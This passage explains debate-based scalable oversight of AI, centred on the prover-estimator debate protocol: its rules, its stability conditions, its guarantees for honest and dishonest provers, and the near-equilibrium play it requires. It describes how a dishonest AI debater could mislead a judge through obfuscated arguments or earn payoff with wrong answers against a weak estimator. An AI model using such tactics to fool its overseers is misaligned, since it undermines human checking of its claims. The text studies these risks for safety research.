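Later work dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an honest debater with limited time still has the advantage, but the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could check. If they examine only part of the argument, a problem called obfuscated arguments returns. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that the product of two large primes is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that no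 range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test the number and see that the claim is false. But to say which range contains a factor, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which no publicly known method can do efficiently.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, addressed this by giving the debaters different jobs:

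1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover divides the claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to their possible combinations of true and false.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the main claim was too high, too low or about right. It gains points if the probabilities for the subclaims show an error in the direction it named, and loses points if they show the opposite.
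4. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round. The stakes rise each time, and in the last round human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, the estimator can give each one a 10% chance of being false. The prover cannot gain much, because it doesn't know which of these probabilities is badly wrong.

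The guarantee for honest provers has two main conditions. First, for nearly all questions, one available prover must know the answer to the question and to every subclaim. Second, the argument must be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability e of being wrong, the main claim has at most a probability ρe of being wrong, for a fixed number ρ. For a claim that needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. For the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4. A July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

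When these conditions hold, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, where d is the depth of the debate. A separate result protects against dishonest provers and requires neither condition. For every prover, there is a somewhat larger estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η can be as small as desired if the estimator is large enough.

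Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a result about trained debaters at an equilibrium where the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds. The estimator must be within α of the best response to every strategy the prover could have chosen, and the prover must be within α of its best result given those responses. If α is below ε/ρ^(d+1), the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

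This can require play extremely close to equilibrium. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover is guaranteed 1/256 of a point, although the last round can be worth up to 1 point. To guarantee that more than 90% of answers are correct, ε must be 0.02 and α must be below 0.02/256, or about 0.00008. Stability and knowledge of the subclaims can also each fail on at most one question in 12,800.

Stronger reasoning could help a prover learn the answers to more subclaims and find more stable arguments, and it could help an estimator give better probabilities. But it would not show that either debater was within α of its best possible play, a kind of bound that language models also lack in poker. It also would not correct a mistaken judge, or make an argument stable when every efficient way of dividing it is unstable.

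A stronger prover also needs a stronger estimator, because the theorem defines the estimator's size relative to the prover's. In the proof, the estimator's size grows with 1/η² and with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. If η is as small as α in the example, 1/η² alone is about 160 million. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but each step of the construction needs the true answers, so in practice the estimator would have to be learned through training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average payoff to tell whether training has worked, but this is reliable only if the estimator is close to its best response, because a prover can earn a high payoff with wrong answers against a weak estimator.
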